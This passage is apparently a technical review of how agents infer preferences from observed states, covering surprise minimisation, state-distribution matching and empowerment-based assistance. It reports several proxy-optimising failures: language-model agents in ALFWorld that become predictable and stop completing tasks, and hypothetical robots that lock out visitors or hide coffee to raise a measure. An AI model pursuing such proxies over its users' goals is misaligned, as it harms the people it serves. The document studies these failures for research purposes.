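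Performance also depends on how resemblance is defined. In another ablation, Waypoints, the agent earned reward for resembling the closest observed state instead of the average of all of them. With ten states, it scored −80 at running backwards, while AverageFeatures scored 12,829. These results don't explain the gap, but they show that a good score with one measure of resemblance is weak evidence of how another will perform.

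### Copying a skill from one moment

AverageFeatures did not work for more complicated movements. Lindner and colleagues tried to copy two skills that a half-cheetah had learned without any task reward. One was balancing on its front leg while moving slowly forwards, and the other was making big leaps. There was no true reward to score against, so they judged the copies by watching videos.

From one state, Deep RLSP learned to make the cheetah balance fairly well, although it sometimes dropped back to its feet or fell on its back. Lindner and colleagues suggest that this state is informative because the joints are moving slowly. A cheetah mid-flip might briefly have the same pose, but it would be moving fast, so a slow one is probably balancing on purpose.

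Leaping was harder for Deep RLSP to learn because a single state in mid-air doesn't show how the cheetah took off or how it will land. With one state, the learned policy hopped erratically. With ten it made slightly bigger jumps, and with 50 it matched the original fairly closely. Neither AverageFeatures nor Waypoints produced anything like balancing or leaping. GAIL learned a different balance from one example, with the head on the ground as well as the leg, but its policies from 10 and 50 examples didn't look like balancing at all. With 50 examples of leaping, GAIL hopped slightly more smoothly than Deep RLSP.

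The falls probably come from the short simulated past. Each backward step adds some error, so simulated pasts looked reasonable only up to about ten steps, and extending them to 30 made the results worse. The algorithm can learn what happened just before the observed moment, but not what keeps a movement stable for longer. Most of what shapes a home happens over days or years, and simulating that much history would require far better models or much larger steps.

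Deep RLSP also depends on an accurate forward simulator. When Lindner and colleagues replaced it with a learned model, the resulting reward and policy did not transfer to the real environment.

### How people read a still scene

People often quickly work out what someone is doing from a single picture. The method that Lopez-Brau and colleagues used to model such judgments is much slower. On a seven-by-seven map, it needed more than 300,000 simulated journeys for each possible goal, because most journeys never passed through the person's location.

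Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past*, reduced this number to ten. Their algorithm starts at the observed position and samples one path backwards into the past and another forwards to the goal, so every sample passes through that position. They borrowed the idea from computer graphics, where programs trace light backwards from the camera because most light in a scene never reaches it.

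The probability of a snapshot x, if the person has goal g, is

P(x | g) = Σ P(path | g) / length of path

The sum covers every path to g that passes through x. Dividing by the length reflects the assumption that the snapshot could have come from any moment of the journey. Suppose the snapshot shows Alice in the hall, which she would certainly pass through on either a 4-step walk to the fridge or a 12-step walk to the garden. The chance of catching her there is 1/4 in the first case and 1/12 in the second, so the snapshot favours the fridge by 3 to 1.

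This approach removes two of RLSP's assumptions. It considers pasts of any length, so nobody has to guess T, and it allows for a person who is only partway through a task. It could treat half-packed boxes as a sign that Alice is moving house, if that is one of the possible goals it considers.

Chandra and colleagues compared their model with people on three sets of puzzles, each with 200 participants. In the first, participants saw a figure on a map and judged which of three gems it wanted. The second added locked doors and keys. In the third, a fire alarm had interrupted someone who was spelling a word with six lettered blocks, and participants judged which word the person had intended and which blocks the person had touched. The model's answers correlated strongly with people's in all three.

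They also measured how far each algorithm's answer with ten samples was from a reference answer, the new algorithm's result with 1,000 samples. On a scale where 0 means identical probabilities and 1 means no overlap, the new algorithm's error on the block puzzles was 0.36 and the older method's was 0.985. On the simplest map, which had two possible entrances, the errors were 0.03 and 0.06.

Inferring goals from these puzzles was easier than inferring them from a real room. The participants had seen a video of the task and passed a comprehension test, and the model had a complete list of possible goals, which isn't available for a real room. Chandra and colleagues also left out some positions that a sensible figure would have no reason to reach, because repeated questions about them confused people. In real rooms, people sometimes do things for no obvious reason.

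### What large models infer from rooms, desktops and files

Large language models have learned a great deal about how people usually live, so they can guess at preferences without simulating anyone's past. But little research has tested how well they do this from a single state. Most studies give the model several observations or a record of what the person did.

Ramachandruni and Chernova provide one of the closest tests. When a 2023 version of GPT-4 based its rules on one of a person's earlier arrangements, it put 44% of new objects where that person had put them. The best method, which used several earlier arrangements and the objects already in place, reached 59%. Current models would probably do better, but some of the difficulty comes from the evidence. Of the people who judged the predictions for shelves laid out in a grid, 27% said none of the four methods had matched the person's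 preferences, and some of them said those preferences were unclear. The best method was also sensitive to accidents, such as a coffee mug randomly left in the fridge.

In *OMAR*, Kreis, Menon and colleagues (2026) use only the present scene. Their robot looks at a shelf from several angles, and a vision-language model describes each object's contents, packaging and orientation. A language model then infers how the shelf is organised and ranks places for a new object. They report more coherent placements than methods that use a single view or only the objects' shapes and positions. Coherence is a reasonable goal, but pursuing it assumes that the owner wants to keep the present system.

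*Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* criticises earlier methods for assuming that the observed scene is already correct. Its tests add misplaced objects and objects that the person would not want in any of the room's furniture. But a language model generated the scenes, so they can't show how often real rooms contain such mistakes.

A robot may also need to look more closely before it can judge what took effort. In an example from *Toward Grounded Commonsense Reasoning* (2023), a robot tidying a desk must find out whether a partly hidden Lego car is an elaborate model or something a toddler built. Letting the robot look more closely improved performance by an average of 12.9% on pictures of 70 messy surfaces.

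Computers contain richer evidence. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025) describes a system that read the last 200 emails of each of 18 people and wrote statements about them, such as that someone was a frequent traveller. The participants judged 76% of the sampled statements correct. A version that used only the current email scored 74%, but participants preferred the full system's statements. In a second study, the system monitored five people's screens for five days, and 79% of its statements were correct. These accuracy figures are hard to interpret because a vague statement is easy to get right.

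Questions with definite answers are harder. In *HippoCamp*, Yang, Tian and colleagues (2026) built three collections of files from real people's computers and asked AI agents questions about the files' owners. The best system, ChatGPT's agent mode, answered 62.8% of factual questions correctly but only 48.3% of those about preferences, habits and plans. GPT-5.2, working through a command line, answered 30% of the second kind correctly, though it rarely found the relevant files. Yang and colleagues suggest that some of its correct answers came from general knowledge rather than evidence about the owner.

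A record of actions may help, because it shows which files a person created, changed or deleted. *FileGram* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses such records to answer questions about a person's working habits. The system scored 59.6%, while the best existing memory systems scored about 50%. But most of the users were language models following written profiles, so a correct answer usually meant recovering part of a profile.

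Some of the mistakes in these studies come from misjudging how something ended up in the user's data. In the email study, the system treated a phishing message as a sign of the recipient's interests. ChatGPT's agent mode found real health records but attributed the user's health routine to the user's pet. GPT-5.2 invented a health journal and then reported that it couldn't open it. RLSP would give the phishing email no weight if its model of the world were right, because the email would have arrived whatever the recipient wanted. A language model may have learned this about phishing in general, but it still has to recognise that a particular message is phishing before drawing conclusions from it.

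## What goes wrong when frequent states are treated as good states?

AverageFeatures worked from a few observed states, but a longer record also shows how often each state occurs. An agent's *state distribution* is the share of time it spends in each state, and an observer can measure it without recording any actions. Designers have used it to reward agents either for matching a skilled demonstrator's distribution or for reaching states that are familiar from their own past.

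### Copying how someone else spends their time

Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching*, train an agent so that its own state distribution, ρ(s), comes as close as possible to a target distribution, p*(s). They measure the gap with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of ln ρ(s) − ln p*(s) over the states the agent visits. It is zero only when the two distributions are equal. Minimising it is the same as maximising the average of this reward:

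r(s) = ln p*(s) − ln ρ(s)

Suppose the target is the way Alice divides her day between three rooms:

| Room | Alice's share | Robot's share | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 60% | 80% | −0.29 |
| Study | 30% | 10% | +1.10 |
| Hall | 10% | 10% | 0 |

Alice spends most of her time in the kitchen, but the kitchen has a negative reward because the robot spends an even larger share of its time there. Once the robot's shares match Alice's, every reward is zero. If the designer left out the second term, the robot would get more reward in rooms that Alice uses more, so it would stay in the kitchen forever. Lee and colleagues point out that the first term alone leads to the most common state in the target.

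The reward changes whenever the robot's behaviour does, so a robot that always responds to the latest rewards can swing back and forth between rooms. Lee and colleagues avoid this by calculating the reward from the average of all the robot's policies so far. After training, the robot picks one of those policies at random at the start of each episode. Lee and colleagues mostly use the method for exploration, where the target is to spend an equal share of the robot's time in every state, but a designer could also give dangerous states a low share.

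A reward that fades to zero on success can't train a second robot. *f-IRL*, a method from Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020), in *f-IRL*, instead looks for a fixed reward that would lead a newly trained agent to match the target. It repeats three steps:

1. Train an agent on the current reward, plus a bonus for varying its actions.
2. For each state the agent visits, estimate the ratio of the target's frequency to the agent's.
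3. Raise the reward for states that appear in attempts where these ratios are high, and lower it for the others.

The third step follows the gradient of the gap L between the two distributions:

∇L = (1/αT) · cov( Σ h(p*(sₜ)/ρ(sₜ)), Σ ∇r(sₜ) )

Both sums run over the T steps of an attempt, the covariance is across attempts, and α sets the size of the bonus. The function h depends on how the designer measures the gap, but it always falls as the ratio rises. Reducing L therefore means raising the reward of states the agent visits too rarely.

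Because step 1 trains a real agent, f-IRL accounts for how easy each state is to reach. In one test, the agent started in the corner of a square room, and the target was to visit all points equally often. The learned reward rose with distance from the corner, since the agent would seldom reach distant points without an extra incentive. By the same logic, a corridor that every route crosses should need little extra reward.

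With one recording of an expert controlling a simulated four-legged ant, the best version of f-IRL earned 82% of the expert's return, while an older inverse reinforcement learning method earned 54%. The two methods performed similarly with 16 recordings (84% and 81%) and on the three other robots. Ni and colleagues then disabled and shrank two of the ant's legs. An agent trained on f-IRL's reward still learned to move forwards, but its return of 141 was less than half the 316 earned by training on the true reward. A policy that GAIL had copied from the healthy ant scored −30.

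### Four rooms in a ring

Suppose a pantry, a kitchen, a dining room and a scullery form a ring. A robot that goes round clockwise can collect ingredients, cook them, serve the meal and wash up, while one that goes anticlockwise gets nothing done. Both robots spend 25% of their time in each room. If the state records only which room the robot is in, and the clockwise robot is the target, Lee and colleagues' reward for the anticlockwise robot is ln(0.25/0.25) = 0 everywhere, the best possible result.

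Other robots would match the recorded 25% equally well. One could toss a coin at every door, and another could spend a week in the pantry, then a week in the kitchen, and so on. A longer recording wouldn't help, because it would only confirm the same figure. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019) notes that such cases are easy to construct and concludes that matching state distributions isn't really imitation.

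Ni and colleagues prove that f-IRL can recover the true reward, up to a constant, if that reward depends only on the current state. The ring example fails this condition because its reward depends on the order in which the robot visits the rooms. A designer could fix this by adding what the robot is carrying to the state, or by counting pairs of consecutive rooms, since the clockwise robot goes from pantry to kitchen on a quarter of its moves and the anticlockwise one never does.

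Robots that learn from video can have the same problem. Huey, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video*, studied rewards based on *optimal transport*, which pairs the frames of a robot's video with those of a demonstration to minimise the total mismatch. The pairing ignores order, so in one of their examples, clockwise and anticlockwise walks round a small grid earn the same reward. Their alternative, ORCA, credits the robot for reaching a frame of the demonstration only to the extent that it has already covered the earlier ones.

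On ten Meta-World tasks with demonstrations that sped up partway through, robots trained with optimal transport averaged 4% of the expert's return, while those trained with ORCA averaged 50%. Optimal transport ignores the order of states, but that can't explain the whole gap, because dynamic time warping enforces order and averaged only 1%. Dynamic time warping has a different flaw, which is that a robot can stop at an intermediate stage for most of the attempt and still earn a high reward.

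### Rewarding what is familiar

SMiRL (surprise-minimising reinforcement learning), a method by Berseth and colleagues, needs no demonstrator. It draws on the *free energy principle*, a theory from neuroscience in which living things survive by keeping themselves in stable, unsurprising conditions. An episode goes like this:

1. The agent starts with an empty record of the states it has visited.
2. At each step, it fits a simple probability distribution, pₜ, to the states in the record.
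3. It acts, and its reward is the log-probability of the new state under that distribution: r = ln pₜ(sₜ₊₁).
4. It adds the new state to the record and returns to step 2.

An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the agent to maximise the total reward over many episodes. The agent's input includes the fitted distribution as well as the current state, because the same state can be familiar in one episode and strange in another. A high total reward means the agent's states have low entropy, so it has kept its surroundings orderly. SMiRL's reward resembles the second term of Lee and colleagues' reward with the sign reversed, so it favours states the agent has visited often instead of rarely.

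In Tetris, the distribution can record how often each square has been full. Suppose the ten squares of a row have each been empty 90% of the time. The row contributes 10 × ln 0.9 = −1.1 to the reward when it is empty and 10 × ln 0.1 = −23 when it is full. New pieces keep falling whatever the agent does, and a growing pile fills squares that are usually empty. The agent can keep the board close to its usual state only by clearing lines, which is also how a player survives.

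Learnfun's objectives led to no cleared lines in Tetris, but minimising surprise works very well there. In *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024) found that a surprise-minimising agent consistently survived to the test's limit of 200 steps. They judged the agent's reward a better learning signal than the game's own. Berseth and colleagues' surprise-minimising agents also learned to play Doom, keep a simulated humanoid from falling and escape enemies in a maze without a reward for the task.

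AverageFeatures failed on the pole-and-cart task, but *Structural Plasticity as Active Inference* (2025) describes a network that learned to balance the pole by reducing its own prediction errors. Punishing the network for failures made little difference. The paper's explanation is that a balanced pole produces a stable and therefore predictable stream of input. But a pole lying on the ground would be just as predictable, so the result presumably depends on the test restarting when the pole falls, as it usually does.

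### The dark room

An agent that minimises surprise can score very well in a calm environment by doing nothing. This is the *dark-room problem*. Critics of the free energy principle ask why, if organisms avoid surprise, they don't find a dark, empty room and stay there.

Hugessen and colleagues demonstrated the problem with two simple games. In one, the player has to catch butterflies that move at random. The surprise-minimising agent learned to do this, since a caught butterfly no longer moves. In the other, the player has to find the exit of a maze where nothing else moves, and the agent stood still. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) repeated the comparison on small maps. The surprise-minimising agent, SMiRL, caught 2.71 butterflies per episode, against 2.29 for a random walker. In the maze,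 it reached the exit in about 1% of episodes even during its best stretch of training.

Whether stability is useful depends on what disturbs it:

| Environment | What changes by itself | How to keep things familiar |
|---|---|---|
| Tetris | Pieces fall | Clear lines |
| Humanoid | Forces push the robot | Keep its balance |
| Butterflies | Butterflies move around | Catch them |
| Maze | Nothing | Stand still |

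In the first three cases, the environment disturbs the state and the designer wants the agent to resist, but the reward contains no information about what the designer wants. If the Tetris agent had a pause button, it would probably leave the game paused, because a paused board doesn't change. In a home, people cause much of the disturbance. A robot rewarded for familiar states might fix a dripping tap, but it might also lock the door to keep Alice's friends out. Like RLSP, it would also have no reason to tidy a house that was already a mess when it arrived.

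Friston, who developed the free energy principle, and his colleagues answered the dark-room objection by arguing that animals are born with expectations. For example, an animal that expects to be fed would find hunger surprising and leave the room. Furutanpey and Dustdar point out that this answer doesn't work for an agent without preferences. A designer could add suitable expectations, but these would amount to a target distribution like Lee and colleagues' p*, so the designer would be supplying the goal.

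Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, found that language-model agents can end up in a "dark room", where they predict their observations well but fail at their task. The agents did household tasks in a text-based simulation called ALFWorld and earned 10 points for success. They also predicted what they would observe next and earned a small reward, at most 0.1 per episode, when their accuracy rose from one step to the next. Every run that kept the prediction reward under standard training collapsed. The ALFWorld agents ended up predicting almost perfectly, but they used all 50 steps and never completed a task.

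The prediction reward was small, but the training algorithm, GRPO, enlarged it. GRPO compares several attempts at the same task by subtracting their average reward from each attempt's reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If four attempts all fail and earn prediction rewards of 0, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06, those rewards become −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3. Making the prediction reward ten times smaller would not change these results. (The real calculation pools individual steps, but the scale cancels in the same way.) When an agent fails often, it therefore receives strong pressure to become predictable, which makes it fail more.

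A 4-billion-parameter model had a success rate of 49.5% without the prediction reward and 1.0% with it. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, the success rate returned to 51.6%. In another run, Wang replaced the prediction reward with random noise of the same size, which the agent couldn't influence. The success rate fell to 23.4% but never got stuck at zero. This suggests that amplified noise is harmful by itself, but the complete collapse seems to require a reward that the agent can raise by making its surroundings predictable.

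### The noisy television

Reversing the sign gives a curious agent, which seeks surprise instead of avoiding it. Many such agents are rewarded for prediction errors, so they go where they still have something to learn. But some things stay unpredictable however much an agent learns. In the *noisy-television problem*, an agent that finds a television showing random noise can watch it forever, because each picture is a new surprise.

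Rewarding an agent for spreading its time evenly over states can still favor watching a screen of random pictures if the picture counts as part of the state. An agent that divides its time equally between ten rooms has a state distribution with an entropy of 3.3 bits. If it sits in one room and watches a screen with 1,000 equally likely pictures, the entropy is about 10 bits.

*CIG* (2026) describes tests in which one action refreshes a patch of random noise, so the agent controls when the picture changes but not what appears. This traps agents that seek prediction errors, since they can produce a new surprise whenever they like. In the *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) experiments, part of the environment was random, and rewarding raw prediction error failed completely. An agent trained with a method that measured the novelty of its state and ignored the noise on the screen avoided the trap, but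 it still spent nearly half its time in the random region late in training.

One remedy is to reward the agent for improving its predictions instead of for prediction error. The agent then gets no reward for observing noise, because its predictions of noise never improve. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) proposes a method of this kind, though it describes exploration that reliably resists noise as an open problem.

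### Switching between calm and novelty

Since each objective works where the other fails, Hugessen and colleagues built an agent, S-Adapt, that chooses between them. At the start of each episode it decides whether to seek or avoid surprise. Afterwards, it scores the choice by how far the entropy of its states, H, differed from that of an agent acting at random:

score = |H − H(random)| / H(random)

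S-Adapt treats a large difference in either direction as a sign of control over the environment. Earlier methods alternated between seeking and avoiding surprise on a fixed schedule, while S-Adapt learns which to favour. It learned to seek surprise in the maze and avoid it in Tetris, and did well at both. On a large map with butterflies, it learned to avoid surprise and caught more than half of them.

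But on a small map, S-Adapt chose to seek surprise and avoided the butterflies. A random agent already catches most of them there, so avoiding them changes the entropy about as much as catching them does. When Hugessen and colleagues put a very large number of butterflies on the large map, S-Adapt made the same mistake. With very few, it caught almost all of them. The task was the same each time, but the agent's choice depended on how well a random agent would have done.

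Results on standard games were also mixed. In a simplified version of Freeway, where the player crosses a busy road, S-Adapt matched an agent trained on the game's score. In Space Invaders and Seaquest, agents trained on the score had about the same entropy as random agents, so neither increasing nor decreasing surprise was a useful guide to playing well.

Furutanpey and Dustdar's method, PRIME, uses one objective throughout. It rewards the part of the surprise that the agent can learn to predict and penalises the part that it can't:

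U = information gained about how the world works − λ · remaining randomness

The agent should therefore explore while it has something to learn, and then prefer calm. With the same settings in both games, PRIME caught 3.47 butterflies per episode and reached the maze's exit in 79% of episodes at its best. But RND, an existing curiosity method, caught 3.26 and reached the exit every time at its best, so these tests don't show that the new objective is necessary.

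PRIME also caught butterflies, but for a different reason from SMiRL. Its record of familiar situations included the number of butterflies left, so each catch created a new situation to explore. The designer chose what to record, and this happened to include the quantity that mattered for the task.

In the maze, PRIME's success rate fell to 4% by the end of training. Every other agent that had learned to find the exit without a task reward also declined, because once it knew the maze, it learned nothing by reaching the exit. An agent rewarded for reaching the exit still reached it every time in 14 of 15 runs.

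## When does increasing a person's control help that person?

An agent that keeps its own surroundings familiar ignores what anyone else is trying to do. Some researchers have instead trained assistants to increase how much a person's actions can change what happens next. For example, if a robot moves a heavy box out of a corridor, Alice can reach more rooms, and the robot doesn't need to know which one she wants to reach.

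### Measuring control in bits

The measure comes from Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, who treat the world as a communication channel. An agent sends a message by choosing actions and receives it by observing the state that follows. If different actions reliably lead to different states, the channel carries a lot of information. If a hundred actions all lead to the same state, it carries none. *Empowerment* is the capacity of this channel, the most information that the agent's actions could carry about its future states:

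empowerment(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

Here I is mutual information, A is an action or sequence of actions, s is the current state and S′ is the later one. The maximum is over every way of choosing the actions. If each action has a predictable result, empowerment is log₂ of the number of states the agent can reach.

On an open grid, an agent that can step in four directions or stay put can reach 61 squares in five steps, so its empowerment is log₂ 61 = 5.93 bits. A fixed box nearby lowers this to as little as 5.86 bits by blocking some routes. A box the agent can push raises it to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent can also choose where the box ends up. If the agent can't perceive the box, being able to push it doesn't increase empowerment, so the measure depends on what the designer includes in the state.

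*Effective empowerment* is the same mutual information without the maximum, calculated for the way a person actually behaves. Suppose Alice can step north, south, east or west, and each move leads to a different square. If a box blocks a move, she stays where she is.

| Alice's situation | Empowerment | Effective empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Four open moves, each equally likely | 2 bits | 2 bits |
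| Boxes block two moves, but she still tries all four equally often | 1.58 bits | 1.5 bits |
| Four open moves, but she always walks north | 2 bits | 0 bits |

With two moves blocked, there are three possible results, so the capacity is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. Alice would reach it by making all three equally likely. If she tries every direction equally often, she stays put half the time, and her effective empowerment is 1.5 bits.

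In the last row, Alice has lost no options, but her effective empowerment is zero because her next action is certain. A robot that maximised effective empowerment would gain nothing by keeping the other three paths clear. Ignoring them might save effort, but it could leave her stuck if she ever wants to go south. A robot that maximised capacity would keep every path clear, including those she will never use.

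### Helping without guessing the goal

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, added a person's empowerment to an assistant's reward:

R = R_original + c · empowerment(person)

R_original covers general requirements, such as avoiding collisions, and c sets how much the person's control counts. AvE stands for "Assistance via Empowerment".

Du and colleagues first tested AvE in a gridworld where heavy blocks trapped a simulated person. The assistant could move the blocks but couldn't see the person's goal. They compared AvE with assistants that inferred the goal from the person's movements. The table gives the share of 100 trials in which the person reached the goal, with the average number of steps in successful trials in brackets.

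| Assistant | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them correct | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Infers the goal from every square on the map | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |

Goal inference worked best when the list of candidate goals was short and correct. When it failed, the assistant had usually put a block on top of the real goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new evidence, so neither of them moved again. The empowerment assistant avoided this because a block beside the person reduces the number of places they can reach. It was slower because it also cleared paths that the person didn't need.

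Calculating empowerment exactly is too slow for training alongside a real person. Du and colleagues therefore used a rough substitute, which simulates several sequences of random actions and measures the variance of the final positions. This measure rewards reaching distant positions as well as having more positions to choose from. For example, someone who can reach only the points −10 and 10 on a line has 1 bit of empowerment, while someone who can reach the five whole-number points from −2 to 2 has 2.32 bits. But if each person is equally likely to end up at any of their points, the variance is 100 for the first person and only 2 for the second. The variance would also be high for a person sliding on ice, who ends up in widely scattered places without controlling where. In the gridworld, at least 99% of trials still succeeded with the substitute, but the person needed more steps.

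Du and colleagues then tested the method on 20 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing site. A copilot could override the player's controls but couldn't see the landing site. It earned a reward for successful landings. Each person played 50 rounds with an ordinary copilot and 50 with one that also earned a small bonus for the spread of positions the lander could reach. On average, players landed successfully in 17% of rounds with the ordinary copilot and 33% with the one that earned the bonus.

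The better copilot mostly kept the lander slow and stable, which made it easier to steer. Players agreed more strongly that it made parts of the task easier. They also rated their control higher on average with it, but this difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of questions. Some reported that the extra stability left them with less control over the side thrusters.

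If the size of the bonus, c, was too high, the copilot hovered and stopped the player from landing, since a lander on the ground can't go anywhere. Du and colleagues chose c by trying values from 0.00001 to 10 with simulated pilots and comparing their landing rates. They could do this because they knew players wanted to land.

### Learning which actions make a difference

Random rollouts become less useful as the environment grows, because most random sequences achieve little. Myers and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, estimate effective empowerment from what the person actually does instead. Their method, Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR), trains neural networks on a matching task:

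1. Record the person and the assistant acting together.
2. Take a state and both agents' actions from the recording, and train a network to pick out a state that really came later from a set of alternatives.
3. Train another network to do the same without seeing the person's action.
4. Reward the assistant for the difference between the two networks' scores for the later state.

This training is called *contrastive* because the networks learn by comparing the real future with false ones. Apart from a constant, the difference in scores estimates

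r = ln [ P(later state | state, both actions) / P(later state | state, assistant's action) ]

Suppose Alice presses a lift button, and this raises the probability that she will be on the third floor a minute later from 20% to 60%. If she gets there, the assistant's reward is ln(60/20) ≈ 1.1. If she would have been equally likely to get there whatever she pressed, the reward is zero. The average of this reward over her actions and their results is the mutual information between the two. The assistant learns to act so that Alice's choices make a difference both now and later. A version that considered only the immediate reward did much worse.

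Myers and colleagues tested AvE and ESR in Du and colleagues' gridworld with 2, 5, 7 and 10 blocks. With two blocks, the methods reached similar final scores, although ESR learned more slowly. With more blocks, ESR scored significantly higher, and AvE did worse than an assistant that moved at random.

They also tested ESR in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare dishes together. A program trained to imitate human players took the place of the person. These are the average scores in three kitchens:

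| Kitchen | ESR | Inferring the person's reward | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

ESR had the highest score in every kitchen, 21 to 40% above the random assistant. The random assistant's scores show how much the simulated cook could achieve without competent help. In Cramped Room, both alternatives to ESR scored lower than the random assistant, so a bad attempt to help can be worse than moving at random.

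In one kitchen, the ESR assistant waited for the person to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another. Finishing a second pot that was already nearly full might have produced a meal sooner, but adding to the pot the person chose made that choice matter more. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) later applied effective empowerment to language-model assistants.

### Does more control guarantee more reward?

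Myers and colleagues also prove a link between effective empowerment and reward. Let E be a person's total effective empowerment over time, with later steps counting for slightly less. Let J be the average reward the person obtains across all the goals they might have, on a scale from 0 to 1. Under certain assumptions,

√E ≤ (β/e) · J, or equivalently J ≥ (e/β) · √E

Here e is about 2.72 and β is the reliability in the Boltzmann model. If E is 0.01 (measured with natural logarithms) and β is 1, the average reward is at least 0.27. If β is 5 and E is unchanged, the lower bound on the average reward is only 0.05.

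The theorem gives only a minimum for reward averaged over many possible goals, so an assistant can raise a person's effective empowerment without raising her reward. Suppose Alice chooses between the kitchen, where coffee makes a visit worth 3.2 to her, and the study, worth 1. With β = 1, she goes to the kitchen 90% of the time, which gives her an effective empowerment of 0.47 bits and an average reward of 3.0. If a robot hides the coffee, both rooms are worth 1 and she picks each half the time. Her effective empowerment rises to 1 bit while her reward falls to 1. Capacity would be 1 bit in both cases, so a robot that maximised capacity would have no reason to hide the coffee or to put it back.

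The proof relies on four assumptions, and many ordinary goals violate at least one of them.

One assumption is that goals are spread evenly over states, so that every state is as likely to be valuable as any other. Alice would then be as likely to want her vase broken as intact. Real preferences are much more concentrated, and most arrangements of a room matter to nobody. Myers and colleagues note that the argument can work for other distributions of goals, but the objective then needs a correction that favours the states people are more likely to want. To make that correction, a designer would need to know something about people's goals.

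**The person must always be able to reach every state, given enough time.** A game that restarts meets this condition, but a home does not, because nobody can undo breaking a vase or sending a letter. The theorem therefore doesn't cover goals that involve avoiding permanent losses or making permanent changes.

The guarantee holds only over a long horizon, when the distant future counts almost as much as the present, so it doesn't cover someone who has to catch a train in ten minutes. In Myers and colleagues' gridworld experiments, each step of delay reduced a reward's weight by 10%, so the next ten steps received about two-thirds of the total weight.

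The long-horizon limit also makes effective empowerment a measure of how much a person's actions reveal about their goal, which isn't what people usually mean by control. In the proof, the person's current action has no direct effect on the distant future, and the two are related only because both depend on the person's goal. For example, buying coffee beans today doesn't cause Alice to be in a café next year, but both reflect her liking for coffee.

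The person must be Boltzmann-rational, which means picking better actions more often than worse ones, and must take the assistant's behaviour into account. People don't always meet these conditions. Someone new to a robot may not know what it will do, and people also make systematic mistakes. For example, a person trying to give up smoking might smoke more if an assistant made cigarettes easier to get, even though their control had increased.

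The theorem therefore shows that empowerment can be a sensible objective when the designer knows nothing about people's goals and mistakes are reversible. It does not guarantee that empowerment will help a particular person with a particular goal.

### Why use control as an objective?

Klyubin and colleagues summarise their principle as "everything else being equal, keep your options open." They point to animals that compete for status, people who seek money and board-game players who try to keep many moves available. Status, money and available moves are useful for many purposes, so they are worth having before one knows exactly what to do.

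*Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) applies the principle to robots that work near people. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws require a robot to protect people, obey them and preserve itself. But to follow such laws, a robot needs to understand words like "harm", and even lawyers disagree about what harm covers. An injury usually reduces what a person can do, so a robot that protects someone's empowerment will often protect the person too.

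In one of Salge and Polani's simulations, a laser blocks a person's path but can't hurt the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam and lets them pass. Standing right next to the person lowers their empowerment, because the robot is then in the way. Salge and Polani didn't write a rule for either situation. The robot has a reason to block the laser only when the person is close enough to use the path.

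They don't claim that this is a complete account of ethical behaviour, and they intend it to supplement a robot's main task. They also note that the result depends on how far ahead the robot looks and which of the person's senses it takes into account. A short horizon is enough to stop a bullet or a fall, but it would lead the robot to object to an environmental law that restricts people now and benefits them decades later. If the robot considers only where someone is, it will protect their ability to move around but not their ability to talk to friends. Because of these two choices, the objective still depends on the designer's judgment about what matters.

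In the essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Cannell (2022) makes the more ambitious argument that a safe advanced AI doesn't need a detailed model of human values and should simply empower people. The argument relies on *instrumental convergence*, the idea that very different goals lead to similar intermediate steps. Alice will want to be alive, healthy and well informed in ten years whether she hopes to climb mountains or write novels. Cannell argues that the further ahead someone plans, the more closely the best plan for their goals matches the best plan for their empowerment.

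Cannell adds that values change. An AI that learned someone's present values in detail might preserve those values after the person had outgrown them, while empowerment would remain useful as the person changed. This is an advantage over RLSP, which favours whatever state a room is already in.

### Options and outcomes

People often give up options to get something they want. Suppose Alice has a train ticket to any one of eight cities, which gives her 3 bits of choice. Once her train leaves, she has no choice until it arrives. An assistant that considered only her options during the journey would count helping her catch the train as a loss of 3 bits.

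In the comments on Cannell's essay, Charlie Steiner objects that an AI whose only goal is to make him powerful would oppose any use of that power, since he might use it up. It might even prefer to turn him into someone who wants power for its own sake. Steiner compares this to rivers that all run into the same ocean, because a kind person, a sadist and a machine whose goal is paperclips would all end up with the same goal.

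Cannell replies that spending and saving conflict mainly in the short term. For example, Alice's options return when she arrives, so a long enough horizon would include them. An AI trying to increase someone's long-term control would also have no reason to change their long-term goals, because control is equally useful for any goal. The title includes "almost" because short-term pleasures need separate treatment. For these, Cannell proposes that the AI learn what people like, and expects this to be much easier than learning their long-term values.

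The reply about horizons has some experimental support. Cannell describes a gridworld study by Franzmeyer and colleagues in which an assistant tried to keep as many choices as possible open to another agent. With a long planning horizon, the assistant moved aside so the agent could walk down a tunnel to a large reward. With a short one, it blocked the tunnel because the agent would have fewer choices inside.

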